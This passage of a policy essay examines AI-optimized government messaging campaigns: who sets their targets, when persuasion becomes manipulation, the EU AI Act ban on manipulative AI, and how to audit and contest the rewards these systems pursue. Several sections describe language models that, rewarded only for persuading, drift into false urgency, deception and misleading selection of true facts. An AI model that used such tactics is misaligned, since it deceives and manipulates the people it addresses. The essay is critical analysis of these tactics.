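The same method can permit a nudge that looks wrong. Suppose someone values parenthood at 8 and the child-free life at 12, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. With the same weights, adopting scores 38 against 12. Pettigrew accepts that a government could then nudge this person into a life they don't now want, although he began by treating it as a flaw that the original standard permitted such a nudge. The nudge would be ruled out only if the person put about 97% of the weight on their present self. Pettigrew admits that governments would struggle to discover these weights, and that many people haven't settled on any.

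Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a fault in each. The most cautious objective allows an action only if every version of the person would prefer its results to those of doing nothing. In Bob's case that means leaving him alone, and in many other cases it would rule out any campaign.

These problems are small for a reminder to renew food benefits, which is unlikely to change what anyone wants. They matter more for campaigns about diet or donation, and for a chatbot that talks to someone every week. An agency could partly avoid them by asking what people think of the target in a group randomly assigned to get no messages, since the campaign can't have produced their answers. The agency would have to reserve that group, because a learning rule would shrink it as soon as any message worked. The answers would still reflect any rumors people had heard elsewhere.

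### What public approval can settle

Governments more often ask the general public. Sunstein cites surveys from 2016 and 2017 in which strong majorities in countries including the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia supported nudges toward healthy lifestyles. The surveys are good evidence that such policies are popular, but they provide little evidence about support for nudging people to pay fines or donate organs. They were also done before language models could write a different message for each person, so an agency can't assume that the public approves of personalized messages.

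Sugden adds that approving of a policy differs from wanting to be nudged. Someone who thinks other people eat badly might accept a few annoying signs to help them. Sunstein relies on a study by Jung and Mellers, who found the same level of approval whether they described a nudge's effects on "people" or on "you", but Cornwell and Krantz found that such wording did change support.

Even if all the findings on average opinion agreed, they wouldn't show whether Jane would accept the target. If 80% of the public approves of nudging people away from cake, that shows what most people think of the policy, but the standard in *Nudge* depends on what Jane thinks of the result. Personalization widens this gap. Suppose a system finds that only one person in five changes their diet in response to its messages, and it sends nearly all of the messages to that fifth. Those people could be the same 20% who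 disapprove of the policy, and the survey results would look the same.

Bovens defends majority approval on other grounds. He thinks citizens can authorize an elected government to nudge them, provided that the nudges are transparent and easy to resist, just as a person can ask her spouse to plan healthy meals for her. This argument works well for fines and vaccines, where a community asks its members to do something for one another. It is less convincing for Jane's lunch, because she never asked her neighbors to plan it.

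Davies, the New Zealand adviser, argues for "co-deciding with communities which behaviours we should be focusing on" before designing any message, in a country where Māori are heavily overrepresented in the justice statistics. A community might tell the justice ministry that people miss court dates because they can't get time off work, and that the behavior to change is the court's scheduling. Some members could still object to the agreed target, and they would need a way to refuse the messages.

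## When optimized persuasion becomes manipulation

People who accept a campaign's target can still object to its methods. Suppose a woman thinks flu shots are a good idea but keeps putting hers off. A text listing the clinic's evening hours would help her, but one falsely claiming that the clinic will run out of vaccine tomorrow might get her there sooner. Both texts promote the same target behavior, so an official who looked only at the target and the vaccination figures would have no reason to prefer the honest one.

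### How a system arrives at false urgency

An automated messaging system can start sending misleading reminders without anyone asking for them. Suppose a health department has a language model write 20 reminders a week and a bandit algorithm choose among them, with vaccinations as the reward. In the first week, one reminder reads "The clinic is open until Friday" and another reads "Friday is your last chance this month." More people respond to the second, so the algorithm sends it more often, and the department gives the language model the most successful reminders as examples for the next batch. A few weeks later, the reminders might read "Final notice: no vaccine after Friday." The same process could also produce reminders that rely on shame or fear. Nothing in this process checks the wording against the clinic's actual stock, because accuracy doesn't affect the reward.

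*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that language models rewarded only for changing beliefs became substantially more likely to use misaligned tactics. The reward favored any tactic that went with larger changes in belief, whether or not it was acceptable. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found a similar pattern in models trained to win sales, votes and social media attention. Small gains in performance came with sharp increases in deception and disinformation. Its audiences were simulated, so it is better evidence of what such training encourages than of how real people would respond.

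The department could restrict the system to messages that an official has read and approved. That would rule out the false deadline, but the system could still choose who gets which approved message. Or the department could keep the generated text and subtract a penalty:

R = V − 0.05 × F

Suppose a system chooses messages to maximize the average of V − 0.05F, where V is 1 if the person gets vaccinated and 0 if not, and F is 1 if the message creates false urgency and 0 if not. If 10% of people get vaccinated after an honest reminder and 13% after a false deadline, the average reward is 0.10 for the reminder and 0.13 − 0.05 = 0.08 for the deadline, so the system sends the honest reminder. But suppose that among easily alarmed people, 17% respond to the false deadline and only 10% to the honest reminder. The false deadline's average reward in that group is 0.12, so a system that personalizes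 messages would send it to them despite the penalty, while still sending everyone else the honest reminder.

A penalty also requires a way to detect false urgency, probably another model's rating, and the system may find wording that the rater misses. A ban is therefore better for methods the department would never accept, with penalties kept for matters of degree, such as how often to text. Restraint need not make messages much less persuasive. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* found that explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that accounted for the method of persuasion could together improve both the models' conduct and their persuasiveness.

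### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how persuasion affects the accuracy of language models' claims. In the experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers measured how far people's agreement with a political statement moved on a 100-point scale, and used a language model, validated against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims.

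Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies tested. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. But it also led the models to get more facts wrong. In the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the instruction to use facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

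Another of their methods resembles an optimizing campaign more closely. At each turn, a model drafted at least 12 replies, and a second model picked the one it predicted would persuade most. With openly available models, this added 2.32 points of persuasion and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated what the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would do:

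| | Average set-up | Most persuasive set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Change in agreement | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

By a rough calculation, a person in an average conversation encountered about one inaccurate claim, compared with six or seven in the most persuasive kind of conversation.

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell further but it persuaded people no better. Persuasion depended on the number of claims, and errors seem to have increased with it. An agency that filtered out false claims might therefore keep most of the effect.

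*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested a filter of this kind by instructing a model to use only true statements. The model still lowered belief by 10.98 points when it argued against conspiracy theories, about as much as in earlier experiments without the rule. It raised belief by 4.55 points when it argued for them, roughly a third of the earlier effect. *Just the Facts* (2026) supports the first result. An AI system that argued against conspiracy theories without using facts lowered belief by only 3.81 points, compared with 11.62 for one that supplied facts and counterarguments but had no instruction to persuade. A campaign with good evidence probably loses little persuasive effect by being accurate.

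The remaining 4.55 points are concerning, though, because the model gained them by picking suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true statements side by side so that they implied something false. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately would have approved much of what the model wrote.

All these experiments measured opinions or beliefs, and the HPV chatbots showed that a change in people's stated intentions may not lead to vaccination. Newer models have also overtaken those that Hackenburg and colleagues tested. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found AI more persuasive than expert human persuaders who had cash incentives and time to prepare.

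### What counts as manipulation

A health department *informs* people by telling them what flu does and where the clinic is. It *persuades* them by giving reasons to get a shot. It *deceives* them if it leads them to believe something it knows is false, and it *coerces* them if it threatens something so bad that they can't reasonably refuse, such as cutting off their income. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, but they usually distinguish it from both rational persuasion and coercion, and many think it overlaps with deception.

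A hard case helps to compare their answers. Suppose a text truthfully tells people that flu killed 40 residents of their county last winter. The system learns that this text raises vaccination most among people who look up symptoms on the health service's website late at night, so it sends the text only to them. Most of them are anxious about their health, although no official told the system to target anxious people.

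The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews the main accounts. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum defend one that defines manipulation as *hidden influence*, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Readers can see the text but don't know that the system chose them because of their late-night searches. If that choice is part of the influence, they have been manipulated on this account. The department could avoid the charge by explaining the choice in the text, but that text might frighten readers just as much. The account also has trouble with nagging and guilt trips, which most people would call manipulative even though the person subjected to them can see what is going on.

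Noggle's early account treats manipulation as a kind of trickery that gives people faulty beliefs, emotions or patterns of attention. On this account, whether the text manipulates depends on who reads it. An 80-year-old man with lung disease may be anxious about everything except flu, and the text could bring his fear closer to his real risk. If a healthy 25-year-old woman already overestimates her risk, the text would move her further from the truth and so manipulate her, even though every word is accurate. Barnhill's version adds that the faulty state is typically, or in this context probably, against the person's interests. Under that version, the text might not be manipulative even for the 25-year-old, if the shot is good for her and the worry soon passes.

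Klenk argues that manipulation is a kind of carelessness, in which someone uses a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the person influenced. A system rewarded only for vaccinations closely fits this description, since it would send the death count whether or not the number helped anyone judge their risk. Taken strictly, the account also seems to condemn the system when it happens to send a useful text about clinic hours. The account is more plausible as a test of the department, which could have checked whether the text informed its recipients but didn't.

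The trickery account seems best for judging a message, because it concerns the message's effect on a particular reader. The carelessness account is more useful for judging a system before it has sent anything. Neither account covers nagging well. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, and a campaign that sends ten accurate texts a week may be manipulative for that reason alone.

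Under some theories of manipulation, the system would not be manipulative because it has no intentions. But the officials who chose its reward do, and they could foresee that rewarding uptake alone might favor messages that use fear. Even manipulation that benefits its target can be wrong, or at least worse than an honest way of achieving the same thing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

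### Yeung's hypernudge

When a cafeteria puts salad in front of the lasagna, everyone sees the same fixed arrangement. The legal scholar Yeung (2017), in *'Hypernudge'*, argues that software which keeps rearranging each person's choices differs in kind from this. The software draws on a growing profile of the person, uses her responses to decide what she sees next, and learns from everyone else. She never sees the whole process, and agreeing once to a privacy notice doesn't give her any real control over it. Yeung considers this a threat to freedom, as IEET's *Algocracy as Hypernudging* explains.

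A flu campaign could become manipulative without any single step looking sinister. Its software might text a man in the evening because he ignores morning messages, switch to messages about his children because he responds to those, and then send them whenever he has slept badly. This would require data that health departments rarely hold. According to *Nudge units and data-driven nudging*, from the German research institute bidt, public bodies usually have to work with private companies, such as telecommunications providers, which shifts power further away from individuals.

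A series of messages can have properties that no single message has. One reminder is harmless, but searching through hundreds of messages for the one that a particular person can't ignore is a way of finding that person's weak points. An agency would miss this if it treated a hypernudge as only a series of ordinary nudges that changes with feedback, and judged each nudge by the usual standards.

Another reply is that the power of such systems is exaggerated. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's attitudes, reasons and demographic details, and found that personalization added only 0.43 points to persuasion on average, and never more than one point with any method. That result counts against the idea that knowing who someone is makes it easy to change their mind. But each model had only a single conversation with each person, whereas Yeung worries about months of feedback. The systems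 in use so far have had modest effects, so her argument is stronger about who can see and check the influence than about how strong that influence is.

### Could the government defend it openly?

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein borrow a test from the philosopher John Rawls. A government should not use a method it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. The text about clinic hours passes easily, but the false deadline fails because defending it would mean admitting there was no deadline.

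The test is good at identifying methods that depend on secrecy, but AI persuasion often works without it. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect, and their belief in a conspiracy theory still fell by 9.10 points. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5% of people chose a sponsored product that a chatbot promoted, even with a "Sponsored" label and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, compared with 26.8% when the chatbot merely listed sponsored products first. Instructing the model to hide its intent reduced the share who chose a sponsored product to 40.7%.

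This means an honest agency can disclose what it is doing without losing much of the effect, but also that a notice at the top of a chat gives recipients little protection.

When the government personalizes messages, the test has to cover whether it could defend its rule for choosing who gets each message, as well as the messages themselves. An official could read out the county's flu deaths at a press conference without embarrassment, but she would find it harder to announce, "We send this only to people who seem anxious." The department may not know that its rule picks out anxious people, so someone would first have to find out who gets each message and what those people have in common.

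The department can't defend generated wording that nobody has read. It could defend only the limits it set and the samples it checked, and it would also have to publish them. People who dislike a poster can discuss it with their neighbors, but someone who gets a personalized text message doesn't know what the neighbors received.

A published method can pass the test for bad reasons. Many voters might support shaming smokers, and a minister could defend it on television. Passing is still worth something because it shows that the government isn't relying on concealment, but the smokers might still have a fair complaint.

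### Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act

European law has a narrower test. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned companies from supplying, and public bodies from using, AI systems that manipulate people in certain ways. The European Union amended Article 5 in July 2026 but left point (a) unchanged. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets it. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word. The ban applies only if all of the following elements are present, with a plausible causal link between them.

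The system must use a *technique* that is subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. Subliminal techniques, such as flashing an image too quickly to notice, influence people below or beyond their conscious awareness. Despite the word "purposefully", the Commission doesn't require any human to have intended the manipulation. A system that learns deceptive methods because they improve its performance can fall under the ban, which covers the false deadlines in the earlier example.

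The technique must substantially *distort behavior*, leading people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Either intending or causing this is enough. Authorities normally consider the average member of the group the system affects, but they can consider a specific person if the messages are highly personalized.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI applies only if the system distorts people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires people to understand their options, the risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect their behavior. Few people who get a personalized text would know the last of these things. The Commission also draws on consumer law to say that accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decision.

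Finally, the decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, *significant harm* to the person or to somebody else. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Its severity, its duration and the vulnerability of the people affected all matter.

The Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions as well as reason. A lawful persuader is open about the system's aims and how it works, gives relevant and accurate information, and lets people weigh it and choose freely.

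Two hypothetical messages show how the elements work together. The first is a true death count sent only to anxious people. The second comes from a chatbot that has learned to reassure everyone that a vaccine is safe for them, including a woman who once had a severe allergic reaction to one of its ingredients.

| Element | Death count for anxious people | False reassurance about allergies |
|---|---|---|
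| Technique | Arguably manipulative, because of how the system picks recipients | Deceptive |
| Distorted behavior | Yes, for those who would otherwise have declined | Yes, if she would have declined |
| Impaired informed decision | Possibly, if the number inflates their sense of risk | Yes, because she doesn't know her main risk |
| Significant harm | Unlikely | Reasonably likely |
| Probable result | Allowed by Article 5(1)(a) | Prohibited |

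The chatbot's supplier might argue that the reassurance was an accidental error. The Commission is willing to excuse some errors by generative AI if the supplier warned users and built in safeguards, but the excuse is much weaker in sensitive fields such as health. The department could easily have foreseen that some users would have allergies.

The death count would come closer to being banned if it caused lasting psychological harm, for instance in people with an anxiety disorder. A companion ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers exploiting people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm. A long-term mental impairment can count as a disability, but ordinary worry about one's health doesn't.

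### What the harm requirement leaves lawful

In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to steer people toward quitting smoking. Some users feel discomfort and stress, but the Commission regards these as temporary and "outweighed by the long-term benefits for users' health", so the ban doesn't apply. On the hidden-influence account, the chatbot is still an especially clear case of manipulation.

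The false vaccine deadline would probably also escape the ban. It is deceptive, changes what the woman does and keeps her from making an informed decision, but she ends up with a flu shot. Under this article, a deceptive method can be lawful if the target behavior is good enough. A public health body can nearly always claim a good target, so the ban constrains it less than it would a company selling worthless supplements.

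Drawing the line there can be justified. The ban carries the Act's highest fines, and the Commission wants authorities to interpret it narrowly. Other laws still apply, including data protection law, which could restrict the use of someone's symptom searches. But the EU's main law against misleading commercial practices concerns businesses and their customers, so it often won't apply to a government campaign.

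Many small harms don't necessarily add up to a significant one, because the Commission considers how many people are affected but also looks for a significant effect on each person. A campaign that gave a million people one evening of needless dread would probably be legal.

A health department might face little or no fine even for a clear breach. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides whether, and how much, to fine its own public bodies. The contractor that built the chatbot could therefore be fined for a practice when the department is not.

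## How a target can be audited

Authorities can't enforce a ban on manipulation, or notice that a target has shifted, until they find out what a campaign's system was trying to increase. The department and its contractor could tell them, but both have an interest in the answer. An audit is a check by someone other than the system's operator, and a full audit of a campaign's target has to answer three questions:

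1. Did someone with the authority to choose the target approve it?
2. Did the reward match the approved target?
3. Did the system's conduct match the reward?

A campaign can pass two of these checks and fail the other. In the earlier flu campaign example, the health secretary has the authority to change the target and the system optimizes its reward, but the engineer has left the old reward in place. An auditor would find the fault only by comparing the reward with the new target.

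To check whether a target was approved, an auditor needs a dated decision as specific as the target. A minister who approved "more pensioners on Pension Credit" has not approved "claims received within a month". To compare the system's reward with the target, the auditor needs access to the system's settings and has to follow up with some recipients to see whether the messages that raise the reward also raise the target behavior. To check the system's conduct, the auditor needs a log of what it sent, to whom, and with what probability.

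### Reward Reports

Most documentation for AI systems describes a model or a dataset at one moment. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a six-section document that records what a system optimizes and how that changes over time.

Under *system details*, designers name the organization that runs the system, a contact and the dates when the reward applies. Under *optimization intent*, they state the goal and explain why they chose a learning system instead of a fixed rule. They list every measure in the reward and where it came from. They also list "oversight metrics", which they monitor but don't reward, and explain why these aren't part of the reward. They describe any known cases of similar systems gaming their rewards.

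The *institutional interface* section covers whose job the system takes over, whose interests it affects and whether those people can contest what it does. *Implementation* covers the engineering choices, including how designers measured each part of the reward and scaled the parts against each other. The penalty of 100 in Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, would go here. *Evaluation* describes the tests designers ran before launch, how well those tests predict real use, and any surprises since. Under *system maintenance*, designers state how often they will revisit the report and what events would prompt an earlier review. This section also includes a changelog with the date and reason for each change.

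Gilbert and colleagues consider the changelog the main difference between their reports and other documentation. A report written at launch soon goes out of date, because the rule a learning system follows in June isn't the one people reviewed in March. The campaign can also change the conditions it runs in. Caseworkers may fall behind when thousands of forms arrive at once, or scammers may copy the texts until people ignore the real ones. Designers can't list all such effects in advance, so someone has to record them as they appear.

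The paper includes reports for a chatbot, a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic controller, but none for a public campaign. A short one for an imaginary campaign to enroll households in a food benefit might look like this:

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| System details | The state benefits agency runs the system, and a contractor built it. The current reward has applied since March 3. |
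| Optimization intent | Goal: eligible households get the benefit and keep it. Reward: 1 if a household enrolls within 60 days of a text, 0 if not. Oversight metrics: refusals, complaints, and enrollment after six months, which arrives too late for the system to learn from. Known risk: texts that attract people who don't qualify. |
| Institutional interface | The system takes over the staff's choice between two approved texts. It affects households, caseworkers and the food banks that answer people's questions. Recipients can stop the texts or complain to the agency. |
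| Implementation | Thompson sampling, with weekly updates and a minimum share of 10% for each text. Enrollments come from case records. The campaign misses households without a mobile phone. |
| Evaluation | A pilot compared the texts by forms submitted. It can't show which text leads to lasting enrollment. |
| System maintenance | The agency reviews the report every three months, or at once if it refuses more than 25% of applications or a named welfare-rights group asks. Changelog, March 3: the agency's director changed the reward from "form submitted within 14 days" to "enrolled within 60 days", because caseworkers had refused a third of the forms. |

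An auditor can use the changelog entry to find out who approved the new reward and why. The entry also shows that she should split the system's log at March 3, because the system optimized earlier messages for a different reward. According to the entry on oversight metrics, the goal is for people to get the benefit and keep it, but the reward covers only getting it. That entry includes a measure she can use to check whether people keep the benefit.

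The operator fills in the report, so it is evidence for an audit and can't replace one. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) hope in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* that such reports will let third parties audit design choices and challenge them in court. To do that, someone would have to compare the report with the code. A 1970 law requires US agencies to write environmental impact statements, and Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) argue in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* that these became a way to justify a project's effects instead of a way to hold anyone accountable for them. They also concede that Reward Reports, which Gilbert helped propose, don't track a system's performance on key measures over time. A changelog shows when the agency changed the reward, but not whether refusals rose every week between changes.

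### Checking the messages the system didn't send

A log can show how people would have responded if the system had chosen differently. Suppose that, over a month, the system randomly assigned each of 1,000 people to message A with probability 0.8 or message B with probability 0.2. Message A went to 800 people, of whom 80 enrolled, and message B went to 200, of whom 30 enrolled.

Since each person had a one-in-five chance of getting B, each B recipient stands in for 1/0.2 = 5 people. The estimate for sending B to everyone is therefore

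30 / 0.2 = 150 enrollments

and the estimate for sending A to everyone is

80 / 0.8 = 100 enrollments.

If the reward was enrollments, an auditor would want to know why four people in five got message A, which seems to work less well. The margins of error overlap, at about 79 to 121 enrollments for A and about 100 to 200 for B, so the system may not have had enough evidence to switch. But it may also have been maximizing something else, such as opens.

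With fixed probabilities, the division adds little to a plain comparison of the two enrollment rates, 10% and 15%. It matters more in an adaptive campaign, where the probabilities change. Suppose another campaign contacts 500 people in an ordinary week and 500 in the week before a deadline, when everybody is more likely to enroll:

| | Probability of A | A: enrolled / sent | B: enrolled / sent |
|---|---|---|---|
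| Ordinary week | 0.5 | 10 / 250 (4%) | 15 / 250 (6%) |
| Deadline week | 0.9 | 54 / 450 (12%) | 7 / 50 (14%) |
| Both weeks | | 64 / 700 (9.1%) | 22 / 300 (7.3%) |

Message B did better in each week, but A looks better in the totals because the system sent most of the A messages when people were hurrying anyway. Dividing each week's enrollments by that week's probability corrects this:

A: 10 / 0.5 + 54 / 0.9 = 80

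B: 15 / 0.5 + 7 / 0.1 = 100

The method works only if the system assigned messages at random, given what it knew about each person. If staff had sent message B to the people they thought most likely to enroll, those people wouldn't be representative of everyone else.

The log must also contain the probability with which each person was assigned their message. An auditor who had only the final shares, 70% and 30%, would estimate about 91 enrollments for A and 73 for B, and would pick the wrong message. She can partly check the recorded probabilities against the counts. If the system gave A to each of 1,000 people with a probability of 0.8, the number who got it should almost always fall between about 760 and 840. A count of 900 would mean the recorded probability was wrong.

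An auditor can't estimate an option's effect on people whose probability of receiving it was zero, because the log has no record of how such people responded to it. The log of the Kenyan reading trial has no data on how parents in the second wave would have responded to the call that the algorithm had dropped. SAHELI's weekly list makes a woman's chance of selection effectively one or zero, so an auditor can't use its log to estimate what calling the others would have done. Very small probabilities are also a problem, because at a probability of 1%, each enrollment counts as 100 and a single person can change the result. A minimum share like the one in the Jordan trial would help an auditor avoid both problems.

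An auditor can use the same log to test the reward against the target by adding a later outcome. In the earlier example, A produced 80 enrollments in a month and B produced 30. If 72 of the A group but only 15 of the B group still had the benefit six months later, dividing by the probabilities gives 90 lasting enrollments for A and 75 for B. A system rewarded for enrollments would likely move toward B, even though A is better for an agency that wants people to keep the benefit.

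### Inferring whom a program favored

An auditor can read the welfare weights from a reward function if the operator shows her the code. Many programs have no such code, or make their choices using several rules that nobody has combined. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022) instead infer the weights from a program's choices.

Suppose a grant would raise one household's consumption by 20% and another's by 10%, and a program gives the two equal priority. If only consumption matters, that ranking makes sense only if the second household's gain counts double. The method applies this reasoning to thousands of households at once. It first uses a randomized trial to estimate how much each household gains. It then looks for the weights that best explain the program's ranking, on the assumption that the program ranked households by

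w × (G + λ₁S + λ₂H + C)

Here w is the household's welfare weight, G is its gain in consumption, S is the change in school days missed, and H is the change in children's sick days. λ₁ and λ₂ convert S and H into units of consumption. C is the value of giving a household the program regardless of its effects. The calculation also allows for random errors in the ranking.

Björkegren and colleagues tried this on PROGRESA, a Mexican program that began in 1997. It paid poor households about $20 a month on average if their children went to school and the family saw a doctor regularly. A poverty score decided which households in a village got the money. The program reached 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and another 186 two years later, which made it possible to estimate the gains. The analysis covers 6,642 households with both younger and school-age children.

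The score ranked indigenous households 47% higher than otherwise similar ones. But the program raised their consumption by much more than other households', and once the method accounts for that, the ranking fits a welfare weight 11.7% lower for indigenous households, with a margin of error from about 4% to 19% lower. If every household's gain had counted equally, indigenous households would have ranked about four times as high as others. The implied weights favored poorer and larger families, and each additional person in a household raised its weight by 5.7%.

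The finding is less certain than it sounds. The government replaced the poverty score in 2003, and under the new score the implied weight for indigenous households is about the same as for other households. The estimates for school and health are also very imprecise. Taken literally, the best estimate for health implies that the program put a negative value on preventing a child's sick day, which would be hard to defend as a goal.

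The results also depend on choices that the analyst makes:

- She decides which outcomes count. If PROGRESA helped non-indigenous families in some way that the surveys missed, the method would treat that help as worthless and misread the priority they got as favoritism.
- She decides which traits a program might favor. If she leaves out ethnicity, a preference based on it can show up as a preference about income.
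- She decides how to measure gains. Björkegren and colleagues used the logarithm of consumption, and gains measured in pesos could imply different weights.

She also needs experimental data on every kind of person, including those the program turned away. The weights describe a ranking and don't show what anyone intended. PROGRESA's officials classified households by income, then approximated that classification using other facts about the households. They may not have known that indigenous families gained more. Björkegren and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest that officials who dislike the implied weights could change the policy.

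For a messaging campaign, the method may produce only a rough limit. In the earlier example of 1,000 vaccination calls, an auditor who saw that the department had called only group X could conclude that group Y's weight was no more than twice group X's. That limit is compatible with equal weights, a slight preference for group Y, or complete indifference to it. She would learn much more from a full ranking of everyone the system considered than from a list of the people called, which is a good reason to keep the ranking in the log.

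### What public bodies must publish

British rules deal best with who approved a project. The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework*, updated in December 2025, tells teams to name a senior owner and record who made each decision and on what evidence. It also tells them to explain a system's purpose and decision logic publicly, and to return to the guidance whenever they change the project.

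The framework's advice on transparency and accountability does not specifically include recording the number that a system maximizes. The instruction to record "all important decisions" would cover the choice of a reward only if the team sees that choice as important. The suggested questions for suppliers are about training data, accuracy and bias, so a department could ask a contractor all of them without learning that the contractor's system maximizes clicks.

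The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template for telling the public about such tools. It is compulsory for government departments and for other central bodies that deal with the public, according to the Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. The guidance in the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023) has departments describe a tool's scope, benefits, task, performance and risks, but it has no separate entry for the objective. Its worked example does include one, for an imaginary tool that assigns school places by maximizing families' preferred choices, minimizing travel time and trying to keep siblings together, in that order. A department that followed the example would answer the auditor's question about the reward, but the guidance requires only the type of model in that part of the form.

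The guidance recommends that teams review their records every few months, and the government keeps old versions in an archive. An outsider could compare the versions and see that an entry had changed, though not necessarily why. Before publication, a central team checks that each record is complete and readable, but the guidance says this is "not an assurance exercise for the tool itself". Version 4 of the template came out in May 2025. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) describes its main improvements as clearer prompts and a reorganized section on data.

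The duty to publish is fairly lenient. Departments must publish a record or show how they plan to, and those seeking approval for some high-risk spending must explain how they are complying. Answering "no" doesn't automatically lead to rejection, according to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025).

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published a record that shows what an auditor would get. *Urgent Journal Messages*, from October 2025, covers a tool that scans benefit claimants' messages for signs of harm, and it openly reports the tool's performance. In 2024, only 15.3% of the flagged messages were urgent, and the tool caught 79.7% of the urgent ones. Both figures depend on the threshold for flagging a message. A lower threshold would catch more people at risk but give staff more false alarms to read. Choosing the threshold means judging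 how much a missed warning matters, but the record mentions "the chosen threshold" without giving its value or saying who chose it. It also says that DWP can retrain the model if its accuracy becomes "unacceptable", but doesn't define the word.

That tool reads incoming messages and sends none. A GOV.UK technical page, *Document type*, counts 155 published records. Several of the tools come close to running a campaign. The UK government's *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations* lists one that checks tax returns and gives people feedback to help them get the returns right. Another predicts how businesses will engage with tax debt recovery, and a third drafts material for government communicators. Government Technology's *DSIT reveals records on how AI helps government* describes a tool that predicts which companies export, so that officials can decide whom to contact.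 None of these descriptions mentions a system that learns which message gets the most people to act, but a one-line summary could easily omit that.

It is also unclear whether such a system would need a transparency record. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. A chatbot qualifies, and so does a tool that scores people's priority for a service. The policy's examples don't include software that picks which of two approved letters someone gets, and a department could argue that choosing a letter isn't a decision about the person.

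HMRC, the UK tax authority, plans to use AI tools to give "automated nudges to help customers pay what they owe". It already shows prompts to people filling in tax returns, and Steen and Lucas (2024) say in *Customer perceptions of personalised digital prompts* that these are meant to reduce errors. Errors can lead people to pay too much tax as well as too little. If HMRC ever rewarded a learning system for the extra tax that people declared, the system would earn no reward for pointing out a relief that someone had forgotten to claim. An auditor couldn't tell this from a record that gave the purpose as "fewer errors".

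Canada's government uses an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire about a system's likely effects. Mehta and colleagues examined one completed for a tool that assesses employee reviews. It included yes/no questions with no room to elaborate, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high. The form covered the general type of data and whether the designers had a process for unexpected effects. It recorded little about the tool's design or how the designers expected it to behave, and Mehta and colleagues argue that the form doesn't require designers to keep monitoring the results. They based this on a single completed form, and later versions may do better.

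Open questions don't guarantee useful answers either. China requires companies to describe their algorithms in short written responses. Mehta and colleagues cite two researchers who read part of the filing for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, and thought someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed what that part said.

Suppose DWP let a learning system choose its Pension Credit letters. The department could truthfully complete an ATRS record by listing the system's purpose as raising take-up and its task as choosing a letter. Nobody outside the department would learn that the system was rewarded for claims made within 30 days, or that until the spring it had been rewarded for website visits. The department could state the exact reward, including its deadline and any welfare weights, in the entry for the model's task. The archive would then preserve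 each version. If the department also added a dated line for each change, naming the official who approved it, an auditor would have most of what she needs from a changelog.

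## How a target can be contested

An auditor can find out what reward a system maximized but usually has no power to change it. To change it, someone has to contest the target itself, or its use on a person, before a body that can change it. Most existing complaint procedures don't cover such challenges.

### Four objections to one text

Suppose a city uses a system to text people about unpaid parking fines, and the system is rewarded when fines are paid in full within 14 days. A woman who gets one of these texts might not want the city to text her at all. She might mind that the system used her benefit records to work out when she would have money. She might object to a false warning that bailiffs were coming. Or she might think the city should help people like her onto payment plans instead of pressing them to pay everything at once.

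| Objection | Where she can take it | What she can get |
|---|---|---|
| To being contacted | The city's opt-out | No more texts |
| To the use of her data | A data protection authority | An order to stop using her benefit records |
| To the method | An ombudsman or an advertising regulator | Withdrawal of the false warning |
| To the target | Her council member, a petition or the next election | Perhaps a reply |

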